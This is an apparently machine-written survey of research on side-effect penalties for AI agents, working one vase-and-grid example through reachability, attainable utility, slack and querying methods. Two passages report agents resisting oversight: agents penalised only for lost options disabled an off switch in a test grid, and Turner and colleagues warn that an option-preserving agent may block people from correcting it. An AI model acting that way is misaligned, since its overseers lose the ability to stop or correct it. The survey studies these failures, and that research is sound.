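Ranking trajectories by exact violation scores is too sensitive to small differences. Suppose one trajectory has violations of 3.005 and 100 on two ranked rules, and another has 3.006 and 2. The first ranks higher because it is better by a thousandth on the higher-ranked rule, although it is far worse on the lower one. Halder and colleagues avoid this by sorting violations into intervals. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 kilometres an hour might count the same as exceeding it by 1, while exceeding it by 10 would count as much worse. If trajectories fall in the same interval for one rule, the planner compares them on the next.

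The intervals also allow the planner to combine all the scores into one binary number, with the digits for the most important rule at the front. In the crossing example, missing the goal needs one binary digit, up to three vases need two, and up to seven steps need three. A step then counts as 1, a vase as 8 and a missed goal as 32:

- top crossing: 8 + 6 = 14;
- middle crossing: 24 + 4 = 28;
- staying put: 32.

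An ordinary planner that minimises this total takes the top crossing. The total expresses the ranking as numerical weights, with a vase counting as eight steps because three binary digits can represent eight values. If the designer allowed for routes of up to fifteen steps, a vase would count as sixteen. These weights are chosen only to keep the steps from ever outweighing a vase, so nobody has to defend them as judgements about vases.

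Halder and colleagues tested the planner with twelve ranked rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with the standard method, which optimises one rule at a time while holding the results for the higher rules fixed. The standard method found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the others, the two methods did almost equally well, but the standard method took 4.9 seconds on average and the new one 0.38. The failures came from the standard method's random search, which discarded every sample that did worse on a higher rule. A solution always existed, because the best trajectory for one rule satisfies the constraints for the next. The comparison is therefore evidence against this implementation of the standard method more than against the method itself. Even the new planner took longer to compute each plan than the 0.2 seconds it drove before planning again.

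How a violation is measured also affects whether the car stops violating the rule. If only the greatest distance from the lane counts, a car that has already left the lane gains nothing by returning promptly. Halder and colleagues therefore combine distance with duration. In a simulated junction where an ambulance approached from behind, the car using the combined measure moved aside and then returned to its lane. Using one of the time-only measures, it drove off the road and did not return.

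The paper's two rankings lead to different behaviour when a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. In the introductory example, avoiding a collision comes first, making progress second and staying in the lane third, so the car leaves its lane to pass. In the list of twelve rules, staying in the lane is sixth and keeping to the schedule is last. The tenth rule, on keeping up with traffic, makes an exception when a slow vehicle is ahead in the same lane. Taken literally, the longer list would make the car wait. Both rankings are reasonable, and the behaviour differs only because of where the designer placed progress.

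### Task first, within a slack

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, rank the assigned task above side effects. Their model is a lexicographic MDP, which has a separate reward function for each objective. They adopt the ranking partly because weighted sums need careful tuning and may give no guarantee of how well the agent does its task. (How the agent learns which effects are harmful is a matter for *Asking or learning which states are forbidden*.)

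In this model the first objective is the whole task reward, including the cost of steps. A strict ranking would therefore put speed above the vases and choose the middle crossing. To prevent this, the designer allows the agent to give up some task value, the slack δ, in order to do less harm:

minimise expected harm subject to V^π(s₀) ≥ V*(s₀) − δ

Here s₀ is the start state and V* is the best achievable task value. If the agent may use only deterministic policies, the crossing example has three ranges of slack.

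| Slack | Courses within the slack | Choice | Vases broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | Middle crossing | Middle crossing | 3 |
| From 2 to under 16 | Both crossings | Top crossing | 1 |
| 16 or more | Both crossings and staying put | Staying put | 0 |

These ranges resemble those for the penalty weight, but slack can be easier to set because it has the same units as the task. An owner can say that the robot may take up to two extra steps. The lower threshold is the length of the detour and doesn't change with the reward for arriving. Slack can also make the agent take the top crossing, the careful route, when a penalty weight cannot. With a reward of 6.5, the middle crossing is worth 2.5 and the top crossing 0.5, so any slack from 2 to just under 2.5 has this effect.

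The upper threshold is hazardous because an agent with too much slack abandons the task, as Saisubramanian and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper. A designer can avoid this by treating arrival at the goal as a separate objective, ranked above both speed and protecting the vases, so that slack applies only to the number of steps.

Their algorithm for measuring how much the agent must give up to avoid side effects can set the slack. But when every route does harm, as on the walled grid, it returns infinity, and the user has to choose the slack instead.

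### Applying the slack one action at a time

The procedure in the 2022 paper applies the slack δ in each state by keeping only the actions whose task value is within η = (1 − γ)δ of the best action's value. Even if the agent loses η at every step forever, the discounted losses add up to δ, so no permitted policy can lose more than the slack.

This works badly when most of the loss from a detour comes from a single decision. At γ = 0.9, the middle crossing is worth about 11.1 and the top crossing about 7.1. An agent that steps up from the start loses the full difference of 4 in one step, so η must be at least 4, which requires a slack of about 40. Waiting for one step loses only about 1.1, and the procedure permits it once the slack reaches 11.1. The agent can then wait at every step and violate nothing. As the slack grows, the agent switches from the middle crossing to staying put, and it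 never takes the top crossing.

The formula is even less useful without discounting, because η is then 0 no matter how large the slack is. A planner has to compare the values of whole policies to get the choices in the table.

If policies may be random, slack behaves much like a budget. With a slack of 9, the best policy is to toss a coin between taking the top crossing and staying put, just as it was with a budget of half a vase. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a general result by Pineda and colleagues that a constrained MDP can be rewritten as a sequence of lexicographic MDPs with slack.

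When the objectives are strictly ranked, this randomisation is unnecessary. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which extends expected utility theory to ranked objectives, shows that problems with ranked objectives always have a policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state. Constrained MDPs do not always have such a policy.

### Small gains and large harms

Like the criteria that put success before cost, a strict ranking allows any amount of lower-ranked harm for the smallest gain on a higher-ranked objective. Suppose the top cell of column 3 has a one in a million chance of trapping the agent permanently. If reaching the goal ranks first, the agent must go through the middle instead. Over a million errands, it then delivers about one more parcel than it would by going through the top cell, but breaks about two million more vases.

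No finite penalty for missing the goal reproduces this ranking for every possible policy. Let the penalty be A for missing the goal and B for each vase, and ignore the steps. Compare the middle crossing with a policy that takes the top crossing with probability 0.99 and otherwise stays put. The ranking puts the middle crossing first because it always arrives. The expected penalties are 3B for the middle crossing and 0.01A + 0.99B for the other policy, so they give the same order only if A is more than 201 times B. If the other policy stays put once in ten thousand runs, A must be more than 20,001 times B.

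*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves more generally that no single reward can represent a strict priority ranking of objectives, unless the lower objectives are trivial or merely repeat or reverse the first. Any single reward that respected the ranking would have to order policies exactly as the first objective does. If two policies tied on the first objective and differed on the second, that reward would leave them tied, even though the ranking prefers one of them.

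A single reward can still make the right policy optimal on a particular grid. If each step carries a penalty of 1, the top crossing has the lowest total penalty whenever B is above 1 and A is above B + 6. The proof is about ranking all policies, so it doesn't show that a designer needs a lexicographic model to get one good plan.

But I think the proof weakens the usual argument for ranking. People turn to a ranking because they can't defend an exchange rate between objectives, but a strict ranking sets that rate at infinity, which is a stronger claim than any finite rate. Someone who cannot compare two objectives should leave them unranked. Halder and colleagues mention a scheme that allows this, called rulebooks, and note that it can leave several incomparable plans. If the goal comes first and vases and steps are unranked against each other, both crossings remain and someone has to choose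 between them.

A strict order is easier to defend between a few very different classes of violation, such as injuries to people and damage to furniture, with numerical penalties within each class. Even then, tiny differences in risk can cause trouble, and every available remedy involves choosing numbers. Grouping violations into intervals, for example, moves the oversensitivity to the boundaries. If one interval ends at 7, violations of 6.99 and 7.01 fall in different intervals, and the difference again overrides every lower rule.

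An agent with a threshold treats an objective as satisfied once it reaches a chosen level, and ignores further improvement. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies this approach. In the crossing example, a threshold of 14 on the task reward makes the two crossings tie, so the agent takes the top one. But if the reward for arriving falls to 6.5, no policy reaches 14, and the agent takes the middle crossing because it comes closest. With a slack of 2, the agent still takes the top crossing, because slack is relative to the best achievable value. The paper notes that a method by Skalse and colleagues requires very small slack, which in effect restores the strict ranking.

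Choosing a slack is much like choosing a penalty for each side effect, but slack limits how much task value the agent may lose, however little harm the loss prevents. An agent with a slack of 2 will take two extra steps to save two vases, and will also take them to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking one. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this, with an example in which raising the slack from 25% to 50% of the task's value removes a side-effect penalty of only 3. An agent that loses 5 points per broken vase would take the two steps to save two vases but not to avoid the one-in-a-thousand chance. With enough vases at stake, it would also give up the whole errand, which an agent with a slack of 2 cannot do.

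## Preserving what can still be done afterwards

All the methods so far need someone to specify the forbidden states in advance. That is quick in a grid with four vases, but nobody could list everything a robot might break, stain or throw away in a house, and anything the designer forgets has no protection. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure harm without a list, and most of these start from the idea that damage removes options. For example, nobody can put flowers in a broken vase, whether or not the designer thought about vases. An agent that can work out which states can still be reached could detect this loss by itself.

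### Losing the way back

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[ γ_r^N ]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. Runs that never arrive contribute 0. At γ_r = 1, reachability is simply the highest probability of ever getting to y. Below 1, distance counts as well. At γ_r = 0.99, for example, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90.

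A penalty for side effects then needs two things: a baseline, which is the state that the agent's situation is compared with, and a deviation measure, which is the formula for how far the current state is from the baseline. In this section the baseline is the starting state. Nothing in the crossing example changes unless the agent acts, so this is also how things would stand if it had done nothing. (Elsewhere the two can differ, as *What the harm is measured against* explains.)

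The simplest deviation measure is unreachability. For a current state s and baseline s′, it is

d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

Without discounting, the unreachability of the baseline is 0 if the agent can certainly return to it and 1 if the agent cannot return at all. Moldovan and Abbeel's safety constraint forbids the agent from losing its ability to return, whereas an unreachability penalty only reduces its reward for doing so.

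In the crossing example, suppose that the agent pays the penalty once, that b is the penalty weight, and that only the condition of the vases matters, not the agent's position. Both crossings break something, so neither leaves a way back to four whole vases, and both have an unreachability of 1. The middle crossing is worth 16 − b, the top crossing 14 − b, and staying put 0. Below b = 16 the agent breaks three vases, and above it the agent stays at home. The middle crossing is 2 points ahead of the top crossing at every weight, so no weight yields the careful route. (This calculation and the later ones on the crossing example apply the published formulas to the grid. They are not results from the papers.)

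With a fixed penalty per broken vase, a range of weights yields the top crossing, though a designer can miss it. Here no such range exists. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, where these formulas appear, applies the penalty at every step, which makes things worse. The agent breaks the middle vases on the second of four steps and the top vase on the third of six, so it is penalized three times on the middle crossing and four times on the top one.

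Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this the "what the hell effect". An agent that has already made the baseline unreachable has no reason to avoid further irreversible actions, much like a dieter who eats one biscuit and then finishes the packet. In the omelette example, the first broken egg brings the penalty to its maximum, so the cook incurs no further penalty for setting fire to the kitchen.

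*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes a similar dilemma in environments that are very sensitive to the agent's actions. Either the regularizer's weight is high enough that the agent does nothing, or it is low enough that the agent may cause harm. The review attributes this to some side effects being worse than others, and says the deviation measure should distinguish between them.

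### Counting every state that is lost

Relative reachability looks at all states instead of one. For each state, it asks how much harder that state is to reach from where the agent is now than from the baseline, and it averages the losses:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

Here S is the set of all states and x runs through it. Because of the maximum with 0, making one state easier to reach does not make up for losing another. A measure of the total number of options can miss such a loss if the agent gains other options. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent destroys a vase and puts something else in its place. The agent may have as many reachable states as before, but they are different states.

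In the crossing example, we apply the formula only to the arrangements of the four vases. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are 16 arrangements. We assume that someone could knock over each vase separately, which makes all 16 reachable from the start. After the top crossing, one vase is permanently broken and the other three can still be whole or broken, which leaves 8 arrangements and a loss of 8/16 = 0.5. The middle crossing leaves only 2 arrangements, so the loss is 14/16 = 0.875.

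With weight b, the top crossing is now worth 14 − 0.5b and the middle crossing 16 − 0.875b. The top crossing is best for any b between 5.33 and 28. If the agent is penalized at every step, the range narrows to between 3.2 and 7.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about single vases. In the grid as first described, the three middle vases always break together, and the agent can reach 46 of the 52 states from the start. Once it is past column 3 but not yet at the goal, it can reach 27 of them, whichever way it crossed. Both crossings therefore receive a penalty of 19/52, or about 0.37, and once again no weight makes the agent choose the top crossing. The room is the same, but this model records three vases that can only break together as a single yes-or-no fact, just like the one vase in the top cell, and relative reachability treats the two facts alike. A designer who uses the measure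 doesn't have to list forbidden states, but somebody still has to decide which differences the model records.

### The tenth vase costs almost nothing

Even when the model records every vase, each one broken adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before. Breaking a vase halves the number of arrangements that remain, so the penalty for breaking n vases is 1 − 2^(−n), however many there were at the start. The first adds 0.5, the second 0.25, and the tenth less than 0.001. An agent whose task requires it to break several things therefore has little reason to spare the next one, and a weaker version of the "what the hell" effect remains.

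This can rule out the careful route. If the top cell of column 3 holds three vases and the middle cell holds five, the middle crossing still breaks two more vases than the top, and the losses are now 0.875 and about 0.969. The agent prefers the top crossing to the middle one only if b is above 21.3, but it sets out along the top at all only if b is below 16, so no weight satisfies both conditions. With a fixed penalty of w per vase, the top crossing would be best for any w from 1 to 4.67.

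Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight in the sum, because people care far more about being able to reach some states than others, and they propose learning the weights from human feedback. Such weights can fix the example. Suppose that only four of the 16 arrangements count, those with exactly one whole vase, and that each has a weight of a quarter. Each broken vase then makes one of the four unreachable. The losses become 0.25 for the top crossing and 0.75 for the middle crossing, and the top crossing is best for b between 4 and 56. Since each broken vase adds a penalty of b/4, these limits correspond to penalties of 1 and 14 per vase, the same as the earlier thresholds for the per-vase penalty.

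So relative reachability can reproduce a sensible list of penalties, but only if the weights come from someone who already knew that vases matter and that each vase matters equally. The weights could also protect a cat far more strongly than a vase, which equal weighting would not do. Choosing weights partly defeats the purpose of avoiding a hand-written list, but the unweighted terms could remain in the sum to protect things nobody thought of.

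### Attainable utility

A second way to generalise is to replace states with goals. The attainable utility measure takes a set 𝓡 of reward functions, called auxiliary because they are not the agent's task, and asks how well the agent could do on each if it switched to it now:

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) Σᵣ | Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s) |

Vᵣ(s) is the highest discounted total of reward r that the agent could collect from state s. If 𝓡 has one reward function per state, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, the values Vᵣ are reachabilities. The measure is then close to relative reachability, and the main difference is that the absolute value also penalises gains in reachability.

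Penalising an agent for gaining options, as well as for losing them, can keep it from disabling an off switch. In one test grid, the switch ends the episode before the agent reaches the goal unless the agent disables it. Krakovna and colleagues found that, when the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, agents penalised only for lost options disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change in their options left it alone. But penalising any change also discourages improvements that somebody might want.

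The auxiliary rewards don't have to describe anything useful. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022), the attainable utility agent uses 20 functions that assign each state a random number between 0 and 1. In the crossing example, we can give each of the 16 arrangements such a number and define the agent's attainable utility as the highest number among the arrangements it can still reach, ignoring the time needed to get there. The expected maximum of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1), so the expected attainable utility is 16/17 from the start, 8/9 after the top crossing and 2/3 after the middle crossing. The average losses are therefore about 0.052 for the top crossing and 0.275 for the middle one. The top crossing is best for any b from 9 to about 268.

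| Measure | Loss, top crossing | Loss, middle crossing | Weights that yield the top crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 | None |
| Relative reachability, the grid's own 52 states | 0.37 | 0.37 | None |
| Relative reachability, 16 arrangements | 0.5 | 0.875 | 5.33 to 28 |
| The same, counting only arrangements with one whole vase | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 to 56 |
| Attainable utility, random rewards on 16 arrangements | 0.052 | 0.275 | 9 to 268 |

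The range in the last row is wide, but random rewards err in the opposite direction from relative reachability. Breaking the first vase adds almost no penalty, because an agent with 8 arrangements to choose from can usually find one almost as good as the best of 16. Each further vase adds a larger penalty than the one before. In a house with a hundred vases, an agent could break ninety of them for a penalty of about 0.001b. The remaining ten allow enough arrangements to do well on most random rewards, but the owner would still object to losing the other ninety.

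### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, put the same idea on a firmer footing. Side effects matter, they argue, because we may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. They treat the current task as the first of two. The second is unknown and starts from whatever state the first leaves behind. The agent receives an extra reward for being able to carry it out:

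r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach some goal state, and F(i) is the probability of that task. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the best policy takes to reach that goal state from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, because discounting here represents a probability of 1 − γ that the task ends at each step. β is the importance of the future relative to the present. Without information about future tasks, F gives every state the same probability of being the goal.

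If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, this becomes a reward for reversibility, which fails in the same way as the unreachability penalty. If the probability is spread over all states, the agent can still lose future reward after its first irreversible step. In the crossing example, counting 16 arrangements and ignoring time, staying put is worth β, the top crossing 14 + β/2, and the middle crossing 16 + β/8. The top crossing is best for β between 5.33 and 28, just as with relative reachability. This agreement is expected, because Krakovna and colleagues show that the final version of the method, which compares the agent with one that follows a default course of action, creates the same incentives as relative reachability in deterministic environments.

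Their rule for choosing β is to take the highest value at which the agent still completes its task. In their experiments they tried eight values: 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and so on up to 1,000. In the crossing example, the agent would stay at home with β at 30, so the rule selects 10, and the agent takes the top crossing. The designer doesn't need to know which effects are harmful, only whether the task got done. But following the rule means assuming that the task is worth doing. Even if every route to the goal burned down the house, a designer following the rule would lower β until the agent took one of them.

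The choice of future tasks also determines how heavily each side effect is penalized. "Put flowers in the blue vase" is a more natural request than "Reach this exact arrangement of four vases", and it needs only one vase. With four equally likely tasks of this simpler kind, one for each vase, each broken vase removes a quarter of the total value of the future tasks, so the penalty is again proportional to the number broken.

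### Box and Soko-coin

Two rounds of experiments tested these measures on grids where the task requires an irreversible action. The first used Box, a grid from Leike and colleagues where the agent has to push a box either into a corner or, by a longer route, to the right. The agent can push the box back from the right, but the agent then ends up on the wrong side of it, so the starting state is out of reach after either push. Pushing the box into the corner also rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else, so that push has the higher relative reachability penalty.

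Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without random exploration. On a scale from 0 (the corner) to 1 (the safe route), agents with an unreachability penalty scored 0 with every baseline the researchers tried. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1.

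For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the hidden performance function. A designer in the field can't consult that function, so the successes show only that a good weight exists. The failure of the unreachability penalty is stronger evidence, because it failed even with the best of the eight weights.

The second round, in the 2020 paper, set β by the rule above, without using the hidden measure. It added a grid with a vase on the shortest path and a harmless way around it, and two grids called Soko-coin, based on the puzzle game Sokoban. In Soko-coin the agent has to collect two or three coins, with the same number of boxes in the way. It can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places where they can't be retrieved. A coin disappears when the agent picks it up, so the agent can't return to the starting state after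 collecting the first one.

Krakovna and colleagues compared calculating the future-task reward exactly with approximating it using a small neural network that estimates how hard it is to get from any state to any other. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode over the last 1,000 training episodes.

| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
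| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, approximate | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

The reversibility row most clearly demonstrates the "what the hell" effect in these experiments. Rewarding reversibility works perfectly when a reversible route exists, but when the task requires an irreversible step, the agent causes as many side effects as one with no extra reward.

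The future-task results are encouraging but less clean. On the largest grid the approximate agent caused about a third as many side effects as the reversibility agent, 1.04 against 3. It was also worse than the exact agent on every grid where both could run, and it caused some side effects even on the easy Vase grid. On that evidence the formula is sound for these grids and the estimates of reachability are the weak point. (*Whether the methods work beyond small grids* takes this up, along with tests in SafeLife. The 2020 paper also tested whether the agent meddles with a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant, which is a question about the baseline.)

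None of these grids quite matches the crossing example. The exact agent had no side effects in any of them, so the unavoidable step was always one the designers accepted, such as taking a coin or moving a box aside. The tests show that an agent can stay careful after such a step, but not how it would choose between breaking one vase and breaking three when it has to break something.

### When the true objective comes later

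None of these measures explains why the ability to do other things should count, or how much. Turner and colleagues derive an answer by assuming only that the agent does not yet know its real objective and that a person will reveal it later. In one of their examples, the staff of an empty restaurant don't know what the first customer will order, so they should prepare in a way that suits many possible orders.

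Until the objective arrives, the agent can only act on its expectations. Afterwards it can do as well as its situation then allows. Its total expected reward therefore has two parts: what it earns on average before the revelation, and how well placed it is, across all the objectives it might receive, when the revelation comes. Suppose the revelation has the same probability p at every step. Turner and colleagues prove that the agent then does best by maximising an ordinary reward that depends only on the current state,

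R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V_R(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. R is the unknown true reward, V_R(s) is the best total the agent could collect from s if it knew R, and E averages over everything R might be. This is a considerable simplification. Problems in which something is hidden from the agent are very hard to solve in general, whereas this one reduces to an ordinary MDP.

Rearranging the formula gives the expected task reward minus a penalty for lost ability, with a weight of p/(1 − p). This weight equals the odds that the agent learns its true objective at the next step, which are 1/9 if p is 0.1 and 1 if p is 0.5. (The paper says that the weight grows without limit as p approaches 0, but these odds shrink to 0.) The weight is no longer a matter of taste, provided someone can estimate p and the range of possible objectives. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*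 (2026) builds on attainable utility but avoids choosing a fixed weight by adjusting it while the agent runs, with guarantees on the rate of violations.

A simplified version of the crossing example shows what such a weight means. Suppose that after the errand, the owner has a 0.5 probability of asking for a job worth 40 points that needs one particular vase, and each of the four vases is equally likely to be the one needed. Breaking a vase loses an expected 0.5 × 40 × ¼ = 5 points. The top crossing is worth 9 and the middle crossing 1, the same as with a penalty of 5 per vase. A designer who has trouble putting a value on a vase may find it easier to estimate how likely anyone is to need it, and for what.

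Turner and colleagues tested the idea by comparing an attainable utility agent with one that pursued only its task. They used two grids: the Box grid and one where the agent should avoid bumping into a person who paces back and forth. After ten steps, they revealed a new objective and measured how much reward each agent had earned and could still earn. The attainable utility agent did better for 780 of 1,000 random objectives on the Box grid, but for only 493 on the grid with the person, which is no better than chance.

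They are unsure why the grids differ. One possible reason is that bumping into someone removes few of the states that a random objective might favour, so the agent loses little by doing it. When the objective was instead to reach the goal without the side effect, the attainable utility agent performed far better on both grids. They expected this, since the method's designers had built it to pass those tests.

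The derivation supports the general idea more than any particular formula. Turner and colleagues say they have not derived any existing method as a solution to their problem. They also warn that an agent that tries to stay able to do many things may prevent people from correcting it, because a correction could interfere with its current objective. This cannot happen in their model, which assumes that people will announce the true objective at a random time whatever the agent does, but it can happen in practice.

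### Other people's options

A robot that finishes a repair with the screwdriver still in its gripper has lost no options, because it can put the screwdriver back at any time. Undiscounted relative reachability therefore assigns no penalty, even though nobody else in the house can use the screwdriver while the robot holds it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the general point that attainable utility and the future-task method protect the agent's own options.

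Klassen and colleagues, from whom the screwdriver comes, define harm by what others can no longer do. In their setting a state is a list of facts that are true or false, every action has a certain result, and each agent has its own set of actions. A plan has a goal side effect on another agent if that agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. The score of a plan π is

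Σ w(G, i) × [ agent i can no longer achieve G after π ]

where the sum runs over a chosen set of goals G and agents i, the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and w(G, i) is a weight. The planner looks for a plan that reaches its own goal with the lowest score. If each weight is the probability that agent i will act next and want G, this plan has the best chance of not obstructing whoever comes next. The weights can also express how important it is for someone to have an option, even one they will probably never use.

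In the main example, a robot truck has to drive to a factory and leaves oil in every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean at most three cells, which isn't enough to keep every route open, so some harm is unavoidable.

| Planner | Facts changed | Animals' goals blocked | Planning time |
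|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17 | 3 | 0.5 seconds |
| Fewest changes | 13 | 3 | 20.2 seconds |
| Fewest goals blocked | Not reported | 1 | 38.0 seconds |

The planner that minimised change cleaned up some of the oil, but not where it mattered to the animals. Klassen and colleagues tested twelve problems, and in five of them a standard plan blocked at least one goal. The planner that protected goals blocked none in four of those five, the exception being the problem with the truck. On one problem with robots painting floor tiles, the plan with the fewest changes blocked a goal that the standard plan had left open. This small result is good evidence for treating less change and less harm as separate aims.

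*Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, describes how to rewrite the problem so that an ordinary planner can solve it. Once the truck has reached its goal, the rewritten problem stores a copy of the resulting state. It restores that copy for each animal's goal in turn, and the planner must either find actions by which the animal achieves the goal or declare the goal blocked, which adds the goal's weight to the total cost. A planner that minimises cost will add a weight only when it has to, so the lowest-cost solution is a plan with the lowest score. The rewritten problem is longer, and planning took up to 97 seconds on puzzles that a standard planner solved in half a second.

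After a plan is carried out, another agent may still be able to reach its goal, but not in the way it intended. Klassen and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the policy side effect, which counts the cases where another agent's existing policy would now fail. In one of their plans for the truck, the raccoon can still get to the fountain but has to find a new route. This measure is stricter, since a plan that makes a goal impossible also makes every policy for reaching it fail.

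In the crossing example, suppose the owner may later want to use any one of the four vases, and each of these goals has the same weight. The top crossing blocks one of these goals and the middle crossing blocks three, so the agent takes the top. It needs no penalty weight, because staying put does not reach the agent's own goal and so does not count as a plan. For the same reason, the agent will cross no matter how much it has to break. Klassen and colleagues leave the trade-off between a plan's cost and its side effects to future work.

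The result also depends on the goals in the set. If the owner's only goal is to have at least one vase for the table, both crossings score the same because each leaves a whole vase, so the agent has no reason to avoid the one that breaks three. Listing what people might want to do is probably easier than listing everything an agent must not do, and one goal can protect against many kinds of damage, but the list can still be incomplete.

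Some harms do not reduce what can be done afterwards. If a robot tidies away the car keys, the owner can still drive but no longer knows where the keys are. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2022) extends the approach to unintended changes in what others know or believe. Krakovna acknowledges the wider problem for relative reachability, that people may care about effects that do not reduce future options. For example, a cat that the robot frightens on every errand may recover each time and still be able to go wherever it went before.

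## Asking or learning which states are forbidden

Every penalty weight, ranking or list of future tasks is someone's guess about what the owner of the vases would accept. If the owner is available, the agent can ask before it starts, and it decides whether an answer is worth the effort of asking. In the derivation by Turner and colleagues, the agent doesn't make this decision, because a person announces the true objective at a random time.

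Suppose that the agent in the crossing example never crosses without permission and that each question costs 1 point. It believes that the owner would permit the top crossing with probability 0.6 and the middle crossing with probability 0.1, independently. If it asks about the top first and hears yes, it has a route worth 14 and should stop asking, because permission for the middle would add only 2 points and is unlikely. If it hears no, a question about the middle is worth 0.1 × 16 − 1 = 0.6. The whole plan is worth

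−1 + 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 7.64

Asking about the middle first is worth

−1 + 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.6 × 14) = 7.26

An agent that asks nothing stays at home and scores 0, so it should ask, starting with the top crossing. With probability 0.36, the owner refuses both crossings, and the agent stays at home with 2 points fewer than if it had not asked.

Asking about the middle first becomes the better choice when the probability that the owner permits it is above about 0.27. The owner is still twice as likely to permit the top, but a yes for the middle secures the more valuable route.

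### Which questions are worth asking

The agent has only two questions to ask about this room, but it could have hundreds about a house. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) looks for the few that matter. It uses a factored MDP, in which a state is a list of features, such as the agent's location and the condition of each carpet. The agent knows how its actions change the features but not always which changes the owner minds. Some features are free to change, some are locked, and the rest are unknown. Until the owner says otherwise, the agent treats unknown features as locked and makes plans that leave them unchanged.

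In their example, a robot has to switch something off as quickly as it safely can. The quickest path crosses a carpet and dirties it. Other paths require the robot to open a door, and some of those also require it to move a box that may hold something fragile. The robot also doesn't know whether it may touch another box and another door, but it has no reason to ask about them, because the best plan would avoid both whatever the owner said about everything else.

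A dominating policy is a plan that would be best under some combination of answers, and a feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it. To find these policies, the program first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change and lists the features the plan changes. It then locks different combinations of those features and plans again, adding any newly changed features, until the list stops growing. With n relevant features there are 2ⁿ combinations, but the program can skip one if a plan it made with fewer features locked doesn't change any of the locked features. In the robot example, it skips 11 of the 16 combinations.

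On the walled grid, the agent should cross in the middle if nothing is locked, cross at the top if only the middle vases are locked, and stay put if everything is locked. Both sets of vases are therefore relevant. Without the wall, the agent never needs to ask about the top vase, because the harmless bottom route is just as short.

### One question, chosen by minimax regret

Zhang and colleagues then suppose that the agent may interrupt the owner only once, to ask about k features. Let c be the set of features the owner would allow it to change, and u(q, c) the value of the best permitted plan after it asks about the set q. The maximum regret of q is

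MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [ u(q′, c) − u(q, c) ]

where q′ is any other set of k features. This is the most the agent could lose by asking about q instead of something else. The agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

With k = 1 in the crossing example, a question about the top does worst when the owner would permit only the middle crossing. The agent then gets 0 when asking about the middle would have earned it 16, so its regret is 16. A question about the middle does worst when the owner would permit only the top, and its regret is then 14. Minimax regret therefore selects the question about the middle, although the owner is six times as likely to permit the top. Given the agent's beliefs, asking about the middle is worth 0.6 after subtracting the penalty for asking, while asking about the top is worth 7.4. The criterion ignores probabilities, which suits an agent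 that has no idea what the owner will say but wastes any knowledge the agent has.

Zhang and colleagues placed ten carpets at random on a six-by-six grid, always leaving a clear path along two edges. Over 1,500 trials, their search found the same questions as an exhaustive search and took much less time as k grew. A greedy method that builds its question one plan at a time did about as well for small k but worse for larger k. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions worked well.

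The robot is no less safe if it asks a badly chosen question, because it still changes only what the owner has explicitly allowed. A designer can therefore use fast approximations to choose questions, as long as the final plan respects the answers exactly.

### When no permitted route is known

Because those tests included a clear path, the robot could always complete its task without asking. On the walled grid, the agent's only safe plan is to stay put. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, require the robot to reach its goal, so standing still does not count as a safe plan. The robot asks about one feature at a time. It stops when the owner has allowed all the changes that at least one plan needs, or has refused at least one change in every plan. Given the probability that each feature is free to change, the robot tries to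 reach one of these outcomes with as few questions as possible on average.

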